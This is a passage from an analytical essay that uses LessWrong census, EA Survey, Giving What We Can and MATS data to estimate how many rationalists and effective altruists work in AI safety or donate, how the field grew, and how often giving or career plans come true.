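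If there were 10,000 rationalists and 1,000 people in AI safety, with 500 people in both groups, half the people in AI safety would be rationalists, but only 5% of rationalists would work in AI safety. The overlap would therefore be obvious at an alignment office but easy to miss at a rationalist meetup.

The two shares can move in opposite directions. If the field grew to 4,000 people and hired another 500 rationalists, while the total number of rationalists stayed the same, the share of rationalists working in AI safety would rise from 5% to 10%, but the rationalist share of the field would fall from 50% to 25%.

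To get from the 2024 estimate of 11% to the share of the field that is rationalist, one therefore also needs to know how many rationalists there are for each AI safety worker. If there were five, rationalists would make up a little over half the field, and if there were two, about a fifth. Nobody has a reliable count of rationalists, and any count would depend heavily on whether it included the 44% of ACX readers who say they are "sorta" rationalists.

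A survey of AI safety workers could avoid the problem by asking whether they are rationalists or effective altruists. No published survey of a broad sample of the field seems to include both questions. AE Studio's 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers comes closest in its sample, but its published findings don't report how many respondents were rationalists or effective altruists.

AE Studio's recruitment would also have made such a figure hard to interpret. Nearly all the participants came from posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Researchers who read neither site were unlikely to hear about the survey, so the sample would have exaggerated how rationalist or effective altruist the field is. Comparing AE Studio's two questionnaires also can't show how many alignment researchers are effective altruists, because people who were both belonged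 in the alignment group. When a reader raised this overlap, AE Studio replied that some of it was unavoidable but that excluding people in various ways had not changed the main results.

Another reader, who had started the survey and given up, expected the respondents to be mostly junior people on the edge of the field. AE Studio answered that about 80% of them had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Respondents who named an employer included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. This is good evidence that the sample included real professionals, but not that they were typical. 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation, which seems high for a field that also has ordinary employees.

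Some indirect evidence suggests that alignment researchers resemble LessWrong readers more than they resemble effective altruists. Among the people AE Studio surveyed, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one in the alignment researcher group and by about two to one in the effective altruist group. The ratio was about seven to one in the 2024 LessWrong census. About 80% of the effective altruists AE Studio surveyed called themselves politically progressive, compared with 55% of the alignment researchers.

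But a field full of programmers and mathematicians would be mostly male even without any LessWrong readers. AE Studio's sample also left out most of AI safety's policy and support staff, who may be less like LessWrong readers. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, compared the interests of men and women among 719 applicants who had given their gender. Interest in AI governance skewed most towards women, and interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers, skewed most towards men. A survey of the whole field would therefore probably find a smaller gender gap than AE Studio did, and perhaps a smaller share of rationalists.

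## How did these answers change as AI safety became a profession?

At most a few dozen people worked on AI safety in 2015, and about 1,100 did by September 2025. The share of LessWrong respondents who work in the field has probably risen several-fold since 2015. The median donation in the census also rose, and the share of effective altruists who were earning to give increased between 2022 and 2024.

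### How large is the field?

| Year | Estimated full-time staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30 to 50 | About 50 from projecting the 2025 list backwards; at most 30 from the memory of someone around at the time |
| 2022 | 400 (300 technical, 100 non-technical) | A list of organisations with a staff estimate for each |
| 2025 | 1,100 (600 technical, 500 non-technical) | A longer list of the same kind |

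Technical work means research on AI systems themselves, and non-technical work covers policy, governance and advocacy. For the 2025 count, the compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed how many full-time posts each devoted to safety.

People who knew the organisations found both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI counted about 18 technical staff there, compared with 10 on the list. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant subjects. The list also leaves out many Chinese groups, and academics who do safety research without calling it that. One reader noticed that the new count had raised the estimates for past years, and suggested the present total might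 be too low by 50% to 100%.

The headline figures overstate growth since 2022, because the compiler also found groups that the earlier list had missed. Organisations that already existed in 2022 have close to 400 technical posts on the 2025 list, though they must have added some of those posts later. The number of technical posts therefore grew by between 50% and 100% in three years. Better searching may also explain part of the fivefold rise in non-technical staff, but other evidence supports rapid growth. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

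Most of the organisations are young. Of the 69 technical groups on the list (leaving out a duplicate), 44 started in 2022 or later, and only MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind existed by the end of 2010. Of the two oldest, the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024 and MIRI, according to the list, stopped technical work that year and continued as an advocacy group.

### Who pays for the work, and who employs the staff?

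Small donors once mattered a great deal to the field, including the 2014 census respondents who gave MIRI and CFAR a total of about $517,000. By April 2026, 30 to 60 professional grantmakers were distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Well over half of the philanthropic money probably comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, though that total includes global health, animal welfare and other causes.

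AI companies and governments now employ safety staff as well. The 2025 count lists 40 technical safety posts at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These figures are probably too low, since a reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Three government bodies started in 2023 or later (the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) have about 135 posts on the list.

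Training programmes have grown even faster than jobs. Research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice the number of staff in the 2025 count. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Employers mainly lack senior operations staff and researchers experienced enough to supervise others, so a large supply of beginners does not fill the gaps.

### Did more LessWrong readers go to work in AI safety?

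The AI safety field was small when the older censuses were taken, which limits how many of its workers they could have included. If 50 people worked on AI safety in 2014 and all of them took that year's census, they would have been 3.3% of its 1,503 respondents. The middle estimate for 2024 is 11%, and the lowest plausible figure is 3%, about the same as the highest possible figure for 2014.

The rise in the share does not prove that more readers changed careers. Eleven percent of the 2024 sample is about 29 people, and the 2014 census could have included that many. The share would also have risen if AI safety workers kept answering the census while more than a thousand other readers stopped. The field grew at least twentyfold, so readers very likely joined it in large numbers, but the census alone cannot show how many.

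The three recent censuses show no further rise. The share of respondents whose field was AI fell slightly, and the share working for non-profits went from 12.0% in 2022 to 6.6% in 2023 and 9.8% in 2024. The 2023 drop is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, and the larger number of students that year explains only part of it. Excluding students, the figures are about 15%, 9% and 12%.

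In the 2024 census, 34 people (12.7%) had found a job or an employee through LessWrong, 12 of them repeatedly, compared with 24 who had found a romantic partner there. Some of this work is unrelated to AI. Screwtape, for example, has done paid work on large events for Lightcone. The 2022 and 2023 results contain no matching figure, so it is unclear whether hiring through LessWrong grew along with AI safety.

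### Four explanations for the changes

| Explanation | What it predicts | What published data can check |
|---|---|---|
| Donors moved into direct work | The same people give less and take jobs in the field; earning to give declines | Shares of the whole sample, but not individual careers |
| Large funders made small gifts seem less needed | Gifts to AI safety fall after large funders arrive, while other giving holds up | Gifts to MIRI and CFAR until 2016 |
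| Different people answered | Age, income and unrelated answers change too; people who answer twice change less | Age, student numbers and repeat respondents |
| The EA label lost appeal while the work grew | Fewer people identify as effective altruists while more work in AI safety | Identification, with changes of wording; alignment membership in 2024 only |

More than one of these can be true. A donor might stop giving to MIRI because a foundation had taken over its funding, take a job at an AI company and stop using the label, all in the same year.

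#### Donors moved into direct work

The best evidence comes from the EA Survey, where the share of respondents whose main career strategy was earning to give rose from 10.2% in 2022 to 15.0% in 2024. That increase is far larger than chance would produce, and it counts against a simple shift from giving to direct work.

The number of respondents earning to give may have fallen slightly between 2022 and 2024, even though their share rose. About 3,250 people answered the survey's gender question in 2022 and about 1,900 in 2024. If similar numbers answered the career question, the number earning to give fell from about 330 to 290, and their share rose because the rest of the sample shrank faster.

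A change in how engaged the respondents were cannot by itself explain the higher share earning to give in 2024. That year, 21.4% of less engaged effective altruists were earning to give, compared with 9.8% of highly engaged ones. At those rates, the overall figure of 10.2% in 2022 would mean that only about 3% of that year's respondents were less engaged, compared with about 45% in 2024.

Employment explains some of the rise in earning to give, since only people with an income can do it. Full-time employment rose from 48.6% of respondents in 2020 to 56.7% in 2024. If earning to give had grown in proportion, it would have reached 11.9%, an increase about a third as large as the actual one.

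The rest may reflect a real change in what people choose to do. The share still deciding on a career strategy fell by 5.6 percentage points, slightly more than the share earning to give rose, so the newcomers to earning to give may have been undecided before rather than leaving direct work. Jobs in AI safety are hard to get, and giving is an obvious alternative for unsuccessful applicants. Effective altruist organisations also had less money after FTX collapsed, which made donations more valuable.

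Direct work could have grown at the same time, but there is no earlier figure for comparison. In 2024, slightly more respondents named full-time work on a cause as their main approach than effective giving (28.7% against 26.5%), though a gap that small could be due to chance. Highly engaged respondents were far more likely than less engaged ones to name full-time work, and less likely to name giving (17.4% against 37.8%). A survey that reaches only committed members will therefore make direct work look dominant.

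Many effective altruists believe that the movement turned from earning to give towards direct work during the 2010s. They may be right, but a comparison that begins in 2022 cannot test this.

#### Large funders made small gifts seem less needed

The timing of the fall in MIRI and CFAR's share of census respondents' giving fits this explanation. Their share fell from about a quarter in 2014 to 11% in 2016, while Open Philanthropy was becoming a major funder. But the different sample in 2016, or the loss of a few large donors, could also explain the fall.

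Total giving is a poor measure of giving to AI safety, because someone who no longer thinks AI safety needs their money can give it to a malaria charity instead. The census median rose from $50 in 2013–2014 to $300 in 2024, but gifts to AI safety could still have fallen. Asking donors which charities they had stopped supporting, and why, would be a better test, but no published census results include answers to such a question.

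Readers still seem to give to organisations close to them, judging by the only recent figure for a named recipient. In 2024, 44 of 246 respondents (18%) said they had donated to Lightcone at some point, 13 of them "a significant amount". Lightcone asks readers for money, so this is weak evidence that they would support a research group that has a large grant.

Small donors also have good reasons to continue. Coefficient Giving avoids some kinds of projects because of constraints on its public position, and grantmakers say they leave promising opportunities unfunded because they lack the staff to assess them. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that much of the field's philanthropic money came from it and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. A donor who knows a small project well could support it when Coefficient Giving does not.

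#### Different people answered

This explanation has the most support. Census respondents are now older and better paid than in 2013–2014, and far fewer are students. By Branwen's estimates, the changes in age and income are enough to explain the median donations of 2022 and 2023, but not the 2024 median of $300.

The EA Survey's respondents have changed in a similar way. Their median age rose from 25 in 2014 to 31 in 2024. The survey team can match many repeat respondents by their login or email address, but about three-quarters of the 2022 respondents could not be matched to anyone in the 2024 data. Some had left the movement, and others had skipped the survey or used a different address.

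An analysis of political views shows that some individuals changed their answers, so a change in the sample does not explain everything. The share of effective altruists on the left fell between 2022 and 2024, and a reader suspected that many people on the left had quit after the movement's scandals. The survey team followed 228 people who had placed themselves on the left in 2022 and found that 61 (27%) had moved to the centre-left, while only seven of 292 people had moved the other way. People on the left were also about as likely to drop out of the data as people in the centre.

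The same method could test whether donors moved into direct work, because around 730 respondents from the 2022 survey appear again in the 2024 data and both surveys asked about career strategy. The published analysis tracks these respondents' politics but not their careers.

#### The label lost appeal while the work grew

In the 2024 LessWrong census, nearly as many respondents said they belonged to the AI alignment community as to the effective altruism community. The census had not asked about membership in the alignment community before, so there is no earlier figure to compare. The share of effective altruists has been lower since 2016, but this is weak evidence of change because the new "sorta" option could explain the whole drop.

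Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, offers a clearer example of people avoiding the effective altruist label while remaining involved in the movement's work. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who help lead the company, have distanced themselves from effective altruism. But Dario has pledged to give at least a tenth of his income to effective charities, and Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined.

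Leaders of a large company have reasons to avoid a controversial label that ordinary LessWrong readers do not have, so we can't generalize from this example to the census respondents. The 2024 data file could be used to check more directly whether the label has lost appeal among people in the field. If it has, alignment members who joined the community recently should be less likely to call themselves effective altruists than those who joined long ago. But newer members might also be less likely to use the label because they have had less time to get involved in either community.

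### What do readers think of LessWrong's turn to AI?

In the 2023 census, respondents rated whether the website's heavy shift towards AI alignment over the previous three years had been good for the world, on a scale from 1 (no) to 10 (yes). The 452 answers had a mean of 6.7 and a median of 7.

| Answer (2023) | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 95 | 21% |
| 6 to 8 | 238 | 53% |
| 4 or 5 | 63 | 14% |
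| 1 to 3 | 56 | 12% |

About three-quarters answered positively, but most of those answers were moderate. Readers were more enthusiastic about LessWrong as a whole. In the same census, 84% thought its net impact on the world was "actively good".

The question was about benefits to the world, so a reader who found the alignment posts tedious could still give a high score. Screwtape, who ignores most of the AI posts, read the written answers about what people liked best and least about LessWrong and found that AI content was a common answer to both questions. Other frequent complaints in 2023 were that the site was an echo chamber, that people there were arrogant, and that its posts intimidated newcomers. In 2024, a language model's summary of the written answers again included complaints about too much AI.

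These answers probably understate the dissatisfaction. Three-quarters of the 2023 respondents had found the survey through LessWrong, where anyone who had left because of the AI posts was unlikely to see it. Respondents who worked in AI also had a professional reason to approve of the change. The published results do not break down approval by field, so it is unclear whether respondents outside AI approved as strongly.

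### Is money from AI companies reviving donation?

Some people who went to work on AI safety have become rich enough to be major donors. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge was worth about $21 billion, based on estimates of their wealth at the time. Transformer put it at $37.8 billion in March, and Pollard put it at $112 billion, based on the share price at Anthropic's November listing.

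The pledge could shrink just as quickly. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the founders can withdraw it and that its value depends on the share price. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, thinks AI donors will feel more urgency than earlier generations, but says few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away.

Ordinary employees may matter more to whether giving is again a common way to do good. Anthropic has about 5,300 of them, and the listing will make many of them millionaires. The company matches their gifts of shares, and Canelakes puts the rate at up to three to one. At that rate, a $1 million gift would bring charities $4 million, more than three times what the 160 people who reported their donations in the 2024 LessWrong census had given in total. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*,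 Weinberg describes a non-cash expense in the company's figures for prospective investors as a sign of how much money charities might soon receive.

The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* treats this as earning to give. That fits an engineer who joined an AI company to get rich and donate the money, but not a researcher who joined to work on safety and happened to receive valuable shares. The researcher does direct work and also donates, perhaps more than most people who chose finance for the salary ever did. A survey that asks for one main approach will record only one of these. The increase in earning to give between 2022 and 2024 came too early for the listing to have caused it.

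Where the money will go is uncertain. Donors who rely on GiveWell or Coefficient Giving will send part of it to global health and animal welfare. Transformer found that Anthropic employees had already given $401,250 to four political candidates who support AI regulation. Transformer also expects more gifts to research groups whose work suits Anthropic than to campaigners such as PauseAI, who want to halt AI development.

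Gifts from the AI industry to groups that assess AI companies create a conflict of interest. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, and has turned down other donations to protect its independence. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. Donors with no stake in the industry may therefore become more useful to some organisations even as total funding grows.

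The expected windfall has already affected how at least one smaller donor thinks about giving. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous diseases and normally gives away half his income, argued in December 2025 that donations were worth more before the Anthropic money arrived. Organisations need time to hire and expand, so an early gift can prepare them to use a much larger one later. Kaufman was considering drawing on savings to give more that year. His reasoning implies that small gifts will be worth less afterwards, which is consistent with the explanation about large funders.

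Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If LessWrong keeps holding its census in December, the 2027 edition will be the first that could record many of their donations. Even then, a few rich donors would raise the mean donation and leave the median almost unchanged. The census would also need to ask about employers to show where the money came from.

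## How often did plans to give or to work in AI safety come true?

No published survey has followed rationalists from a stated plan to its outcome, so nobody knows what share of them carry out their plans. There are partial figures for neighbouring groups. Effective altruists who took the EA Survey two rounds in a row gave about as much as they had planned. Perhaps 40% of the people who had pledged a tenth of their income to effective charities gave anything to such charities in 2023. One selective AI safety programme reports that about 80% of its alumni work in the field.

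### What would a real answer need?

To measure how often plans came true, researchers would have to ask people about their plans and then follow up with the same people some years later, including those who had lost interest. Those who lost interest are the hardest to reach, because someone who gave up on AI safety in 2023 has little reason to open an email about it in 2026.

The LessWrong census has an optional ID key that can match some respondents across rounds. Screwtape has kept it partly out of curiosity about whether people become more rational after years on the site. Nobody appears to have used the key to study careers or donations.

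Such a study would be small. About half of the 2024 census respondents had taken an earlier census, so perhaps 80 of the 160 who reported a donation could in principle have their answers compared over time, and fewer will have entered a matching key. Careers would be even harder to study because, without a question about plans, the key could show only who had moved into or out of the "Computers (AI)" category.

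A survey of AI safety workers that counts how many used to read LessWrong can't show how often readers' plans to work in the field came true. The table illustrates why, using invented numbers for two cases in which the field has 100 workers.

| Invented example | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who planned to work in AI safety | 1,000 | 100 |
| Those who had such a job five years later | 50 | 50 |
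| Other readers who ended up in the field | 20 | 20 |
| Workers who never read LessWrong | 30 | 30 |
| Share of workers who once read LessWrong | 70% | 70% |
| Conversion rate of readers with a plan | 5% | 50% |

A survey of the workers would produce the same result in both cases, although plans came true ten times as often in case B. This is because the survey would leave out the people who planned to enter the field and did not (950 in case A and 50 in case B).

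### Do effective altruists give what they plan to give?

Giving is easier to study, because the EA Survey used to ask people how much they had given the previous year and how much they planned to give in the current one. Rethink Priorities used anonymised email addresses to match 441 people who took both the 2019 and 2020 surveys, and compared their plans for 2019 with the donations they later reported.

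The median person gave $68 more than planned, and the mean was $1,139 more. Many people gave far more or far less than they had planned. Chance was an unlikely explanation for the small overall excess in a test that ranked the differences by size, but tests that resampled the data were inconclusive. People who had taken Giving What We Can's pledge came about as close to their plans as people who had not.

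The giving plans were fairly easy to fulfil. The 2019 survey came out in August, when the year was more than half over, and some respondents had presumably made part of their donations already. Most plans were also unambitious. In the 2018 to 2020 surveys, the median difference between what a person had given the previous year and what they planned to give that year was zero. A plan to keep giving as before is easier to fulfil than a student's plan to start giving.

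People in the matched group were probably also more likely than average to keep their plans, since those who did may be more willing to fill in the next survey. Rethink Priorities therefore also compared all the plans with all the donations reported a year later, without matching individuals. The table pools the plans and donations for 2018 and 2019, except in the last row, which covers the matched group.

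| Group | Median donation minus median plan | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | −$458 | −$609 to −$308 |
| Involved in effective altruism before 2019 | −$157 | −$337 to $23 |
| Giving What We Can pledgers | −$1,027 | −$1,477 to −$578 |
| People matched across surveys | $94 | −$757 to $945 |

At face value, effective altruists gave much less than they had planned. The median planned donation for 2019 was $1,075, and the median donation reported for that year was $528, about half as much.

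But different people supplied the two figures. About 450 fewer people took the survey in 2020 than in 2019, and some of the 2020 respondents were newcomers, who tend to give less. Leaving out recent arrivals cuts the shortfall to $157. However, if the people who stopped answering were less committed than those who stayed, the true shortfall was larger than the table shows. Pledgers have the biggest gap in dollars, but they also give more than others, so their gap may not be the biggest proportionally.

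Established donors probably give roughly what they say they will within the year, and effective altruists as a whole probably give somewhat less than they plan. There are no later donation figures for repeating the comparison.

### How many people keep a lifetime pledge?

Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge is a much longer test of people's intentions, because they sign it for life. More than 10,000 people have pledged to give 10% of their income to highly effective charities.

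Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, used the organisation's records to estimate how many pledgers report a donation in each year after signing. The data cover people who signed between 2013 and 2023, and this curve fits them closely:

share recording a donation = 27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × (1 − 0.48)^t

Here t is the number of years since the pledge. The first term is the share of pledgers who seem to keep recording donations indefinitely. The rest of the formula describes the others who still record donations, a group that shrinks by 48% a year.

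| Years since the pledge | Share recording a donation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 29% |

The people who kept recording their donations gave a steady average of about $8,500 a year, but Whitfield found that the average pledger's giving falls over time. An earlier evaluation, covering 2020 to 2022, had concluded that it held level or even rose, because larger gifts from those who stayed made up for those who left. Whitfield had more data and estimated those two trends separately.

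These percentages are a loose guide to who keeps the pledge. They include anyone who recorded a donation of any size, so some of the 59% gave far less than a tenth of their income. Other pledgers give without recording it, which the pledge allows. Pledgers can also enter a recurring donation, and until recently the system counted it every year unless they cancelled it. Some of the donors at the floor may therefore have stopped giving long ago. A very preliminary analysis suggested that correcting for this could cut the estimate of recorded lifetime donations by 20% or more.

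#### What the silent pledgers do

About 65% of people who had made a Giving What We Can pledge before 2023 recorded no donations that year. Only about 10% of them replied to a first survey, compared with 37% of other pledgers. Of the 48 who replied, 28 had given to highly effective charities without recording it. If those 48 were typical, almost $25 million in donations went unrecorded each year, which Whitfield's team found hard to believe.

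The team then emailed 50 people who had not responded to the first survey and also contacted 25 on LinkedIn. Six reported how much they had donated to highly effective charities in 2023, and all six said zero. Two others said they had donated but gave no amount, and one of them was unsure how much had gone to highly effective charities.

The total share of pledgers who gave in 2023 depends on which group of non-recorders was typical. If everyone who ignored the first survey gave nothing, only about 5% of non-recorders donated. Adding them to the 35% who recorded a donation makes a little under 40%. If the silent majority behaved like the 48 who replied at once, the total would be about 73%. Six answers are very few, but a pledger who had given would have had less reason to avoid the question, so the truth is probably nearer to 40%. (Whitfield's text at one point has 40% of pledgers not donating,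 but the calculation behind it gives 40% who did.)

Most people who answered the follow-up said they meant to donate in future or had lacked the income in 2023. Income does seem to matter. In EA Survey data from 2018, people who had pledged a tenth of their income were far more likely to keep the pledge if they earned more than $100,000 than if they earned less than $30,000. Age and the date of the pledge made no detectable difference.

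In comments on the evaluation, a reader pointed out that about a third of pledgers had not reported any donation by February 2023, and argued that the website's description of pledgers as a giving community could mislead people. A Giving What We Can staff member defended the wording as accurate but agreed that the organisation had no reliable estimate of how many people fulfil the pledge. This had changed little by the time of *GWWC's 2026 strategy* (2026), which reports that staff can see the giving of only about 30% of pledgers. The strategy describes weak evidence that many of the others are not meeting their pledge, and even weaker evidence that many give without recording it.

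Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that people drop out faster than previously estimated, so the percentages in the table are probably somewhat too high. It also found that those who stay give more over time.

About 10% of people who took a temporary Trial Pledge have gone on to take the lifetime pledge, and they stay much longer than the average pledger. The trial may strengthen the habit of giving, or it may filter out people who would have lapsed.

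People who keep a giving pledge might have donated the money anyway. Using surveys of pledgers, Whitfield estimated that only about a third of their donations happened because of Giving What We Can.

#### Does a lapsed pledge mean leaving effective altruism?

Pledge records are among the few data that follow effective altruists for as long as ten years, so they also give a rough idea of how many leave the movement, though they probably overstate it. A pledger who quits a bank to work for a charity on half the salary may stop donating while becoming more involved. Using the floor of 28% as the share of effective altruists who stay in the movement would therefore count many active members as having left. The EA Survey can't show how many leave either, because respondents who aren't matched from one round to the next have not necessarily left.

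### Did people who planned to earn to give do so?

The EA Survey allows a crude comparison between planned and actual careers. In 2019 it asked which broad career paths people planned to follow, and in 2020 it asked which option best described their current career.

| Earning to give | Planned (2019) | Current career (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 28.3% | 15.1% |
| Non-students | 26.2% | 23.2% |
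| Students and people of unknown status | about 35% | about 7% |

The overall share fell by almost half, but nearly all of the fall was among students and people whose status was unknown (the last row is calculated from the other two). Students can plan to earn to give, but few are doing it yet. Among people who had left education, the share with the career was almost as large as the share with the plan, so the overall fall doesn't necessarily mean that many people failed to follow through.

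That near-match is only suggestive, because the two surveys reached different people and offered different lists of options. The 2019 figures imply that roughly 200 people in the last row intended to earn to give. Following them into their first jobs would have shown what share did so, but no such follow-up seems to have been published.

### Where do alumni of AI safety programmes end up?

Most of the evidence on AI safety careers comes from training programmes that track their own alumni. These people have applied, won a place and spent weeks or months on the work, which is more than stating an intention.

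MATS, which pairs fellows with experienced researchers for 12 weeks, said when advertising its summer 2026 round that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. It had trained 446 fellows by then. LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London where small teams each write a research paper, gave a figure of 90% for its own alumni. It listed Coefficient Giving among the places they went, so its definition covers funders as well as research groups. Both figures come from recruitment notices, and programmes trying to attract applicants have a reason to count generously.

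MATS had earlier surveyed alumni of its first four programmes (utilistrutil, 2024, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*) and followed up the 36 scholars who stayed on for an extension after a later programme.

| Count | People counted | Time since the programme | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, 2026 intake notice | Alumni of earlier cohorts | Varies | 90% went on to work in AI safety or security |
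| MATS, 2026 intake notice | Alumni among 446 fellows | Up to about four years | About 80% work directly in AI safety or security |
| MATS alumni survey, 2024 | 72 respondents (46% of alumni) | Roughly six months to two years | 78% do alignment research |
| MATS extension, 2024 | 36 scholars | About five months | 61% full-time on AI safety, 22% on some related work |

The 2024 survey had 72 respondents, 46% of alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in all. About 56 of the respondents (78%) were doing alignment research. The share among all alumni could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 85 were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni who left the field had less reason to reply, so the share was probably below 78%.

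The success rate depends nearly as much on what counts as success. The 78% combines 49% who were employed or interning with 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Independent research can be a funded full-time project or something people do between job applications. Five months after the extension, a third of those scholars were also working independently. If only jobs and internships count, the 2024 rate among respondents is about half.

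The line between AI safety and ordinary AI development is unclear. In an update to the 2024 analysis, MATS listed three alumni who had described themselves as working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). One of them worked on both alignment and pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at Anthropic. Another was at an incubator, working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Both might have counted as working in AI safety on a different survey form.

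#### The 2025 alumni survey

A larger survey in the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, about 28% of alumni if MATS sent it to all 446 fellows. MATS warns that the respondents are heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

The results also contradict each other. The written summary gives the share working for AI safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort. The table behind it gives 83% to 100%, or about 101 of 106 people overall. For the newest cohort, the table lists all 18 respondents as working at a frontier lab (one of the companies that build the most advanced AI) and 17 of them as working at an AI safety organisation. The table cannot be a count of current employers unless nearly everyone had two jobs. The summary's range is more believable and is consistent with the 80% in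 the recruitment notice.

Other outcomes depend on how long ago people took part. About 12 of the 33 respondents from the two newest cohorts had published since the programme, compared with 10 of the 12 from a cohort two rounds earlier, but the newer alumni had hardly had time to publish. Career changes also take time, so a survey held soon after a programme will miss people who enter the field later and count some who soon leave.

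#### Other ways to count

Shorter courses are less directly tied to employment. ARENA teaches machine learning skills for AI safety in five weeks, and one of its four aims is to speed up participants' move into the field. ARENA judged its May and June 2026 course a success on all four aims, and the 26 participants rated their enjoyment at 8.8 out of 10 on average. The 29 participants in the course at the start of the year gave an average of 9.7. These ratings don't measure how many participants went on to work in AI safety, though people who enjoy a course may be more likely to continue.

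80,000 Hours has tracked an even earlier step, changes in people's career plans. A student who reads its advice and decides to pursue AI policy instead of corporate law has changed plans, but may still not get a job in the field.

Using public profiles avoids the problem of survey non-response. Of 647 current and former fellows at nine programmes, 72 (11%) had gone on to another fellowship, as had 15 of 218 (7%) at MATS. By a rough estimate from the same profiles, about 30 people worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. But profiles can be out of date, and whoever reads them has to judge which jobs count as AI safety.

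### How far do scarce places limit conversion?

People who plan to donate need only an income and the willingness to give some of it away, but those who plan to work in AI safety usually also need an employer, funder or programme to accept them.

AI safety fellowships usually reject applicants. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and the rest were scored on research, technical and other skills. The top 600 or so could then apply to particular mentors, and about 120 received offers, or 5.5% of all applicants and a fifth of those who reached the last stage. Many other fellowships are even more selective.

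About 2,080 of the 2,200 applicants would have been turned away even if all had been equally able and determined. A low conversion rate among applicants is therefore poor evidence that they didn't really want the work. Many are persistent. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the applicants (26%) had applied in an earlier round.

Someone with a 5.5% chance of an offer in each round would still have only about a 20% chance of getting at least one in four attempts. But applicants differ. A strong applicant who narrowly missed out could have much better odds the next time, while one who lacks the skills could apply for years without success.

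Rejected applicants can also go on to work in AI safety. If 80% of the 120 people with offers later did so, they would make up 96 people, or 4.4% of all applicants. If 10% of the rejected applicants also entered the field by another route, the share would rise to about 14%, and if 30% did, to about 33%. The share therefore depends mostly on the rejected applicants, but alumni surveys leave them out and nobody seems to have published a follow-up of them.

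The shortage of places is only part of the explanation. Applying online takes little effort, and some applicants would have turned down a place or left the field soon after. Because programmes select by skill, adding places would not necessarily add as many researchers, especially while employers are short of people who can supervise new ones. To separate weak intentions from a lack of places, a programme could follow applicants just above and just below its cut-off. The two groups should be about equally keen and able, so a large difference in their later careers would show that getting a place had a large effect.

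### What do people in the field say led them there?

In its 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS concluded that people named connections and credentials more often than skills. This is true of all the connection and credential answers combined, but skills were the most common single answer.

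These replies are more useful for designing a programme than for estimating conversion, because a rejected applicant might have had the same skills and an unsuccessful alumnus might have had a reference from the same mentor. Open Philanthropy's surveys of what led people into the field have the same limit. If most respondents named LessWrong, that would show that the site had mattered to people who got in, but the number of equally inspired readers who are now doing something else would still be unknown.

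### Why can't these rates be applied to the census?

Each rate describes people who had already done something about their plans. The matched donors had completed two surveys of effective altruists, the pledgers had signed a public promise, and the MATS alumni had passed a selection process that rejects about 19 applicants in 20. The LessWrong census has no comparable group of planners, so these rates can't be applied to it.

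The nearest substitute in the census is membership of the AI alignment community, which 62 people claimed in 2024. Applying MATS's 80% to them would put about 50 respondents in AI safety jobs, more than the highest estimate based on their fields of work. That rate may be too high for this group, because MATS selects its fellows and anyone can claim to be a member of the community.

The giving figures suggest that an effective altruist who donates every year will probably give about as much next year as planned. A new 10% pledger has somewhat less than a 30% chance of recording a donation five years later. The chance of making a donation is higher, but unknown. Neither prediction covers LessWrong readers who earn little now and plan to give generously at 45, as Alexander did when he was a student. Testing whether they follow through would take about 20 years, and the census has existed for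 only 17.
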